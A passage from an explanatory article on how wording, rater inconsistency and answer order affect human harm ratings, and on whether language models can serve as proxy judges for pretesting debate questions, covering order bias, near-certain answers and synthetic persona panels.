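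It is unclear how much of this is due to wording. Nobody in that dataset rated the same request twice, so ordinary inconsistency could account for much of it. In a second dataset, where people sometimes rated identical exchanges more than once, one rater scored the same greeting and reply 10, 50 and 100. The requests within the three pairs were also not exactly equivalent. For example, one reactor request involved ignoring alarms, while the other involved suppressing automatic shutdown.

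Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would produce better models. For debate, using inconsistency to find badly worded questions would be safer than using it to dismiss judges.

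### Language models as trial judges

Pretesting every claim on people would be slow, so it would help if language models could stand in for them. A model would not need to share people's opinions, but it would need to react to changes in wording as people do. The evidence on that is discouraging. Tjuatja and colleagues found that models respond to such changes differently from people, according to the review of earlier work in Kim and Cho's *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026).

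Answer order also affects models differently from people. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, altered World Values Survey questions in ten ways. According to Kang, they ran 334,800 simulated interviews with 18 models, and almost all the models favoured the last answer. People do that when they hear the answers, but usually favour the early ones when they read them. Pretesting a written question on these models could therefore predict an order effect in the wrong direction. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* found that order and labels governed 43 models' answers to questions from a US census survey, and that the models tended to choose whichever answer was labelled "A".

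Kang's test of the QQ equality on a language model exposed a different problem, which was that the model was often nearly certain of its answer. Kang gave pairs of questions, many from the classic polls, to a small model with 4 billion parameters and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% on one answer in over half of the measurements. The same was true of seven pairs out of eight when Kang told it to answer as a survey respondent in the year of the original poll.

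A model that is 99% certain will usually either keep its answer or flip completely, so it is little help in estimating the size of a shift among people, where a sample that splits 60 to 40 can move by 5 points. Swapping the "A" and "B" labels on the answers also changed whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs that Kang tested both ways. Larger models may behave differently, but anyone who uses a model for pretesting should first check that its answers vary enough to be informative.

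Giving a model many characters to play might restore the variety. Kim and Cho had two models each answer as about 8,000 invented Koreans, but the results differed from a national survey on media and AI use by an average of 14 to 19 points. One model exaggerated differences between age groups, and the other's answers looked like acquiescence.

Kim and Cho then used 30% of the real survey responses to correct the simulated ones. For groups defined by age and sex, this reduced the error from 18.3 to 4.9 points for one model and from 15.1 to 4.4 for the other. But estimating directly from those real responses gave an error of 3.6 points. The corrected simulation was more accurate than the best estimate from real data only when there were fewer than about 250 to 860 real responses, depending on the model, and then by at most 2.3 points. A debate organiser who can recruit a few hundred human judges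 would probably learn more from a split-ballot experiment on them than from thousands of simulated judges.
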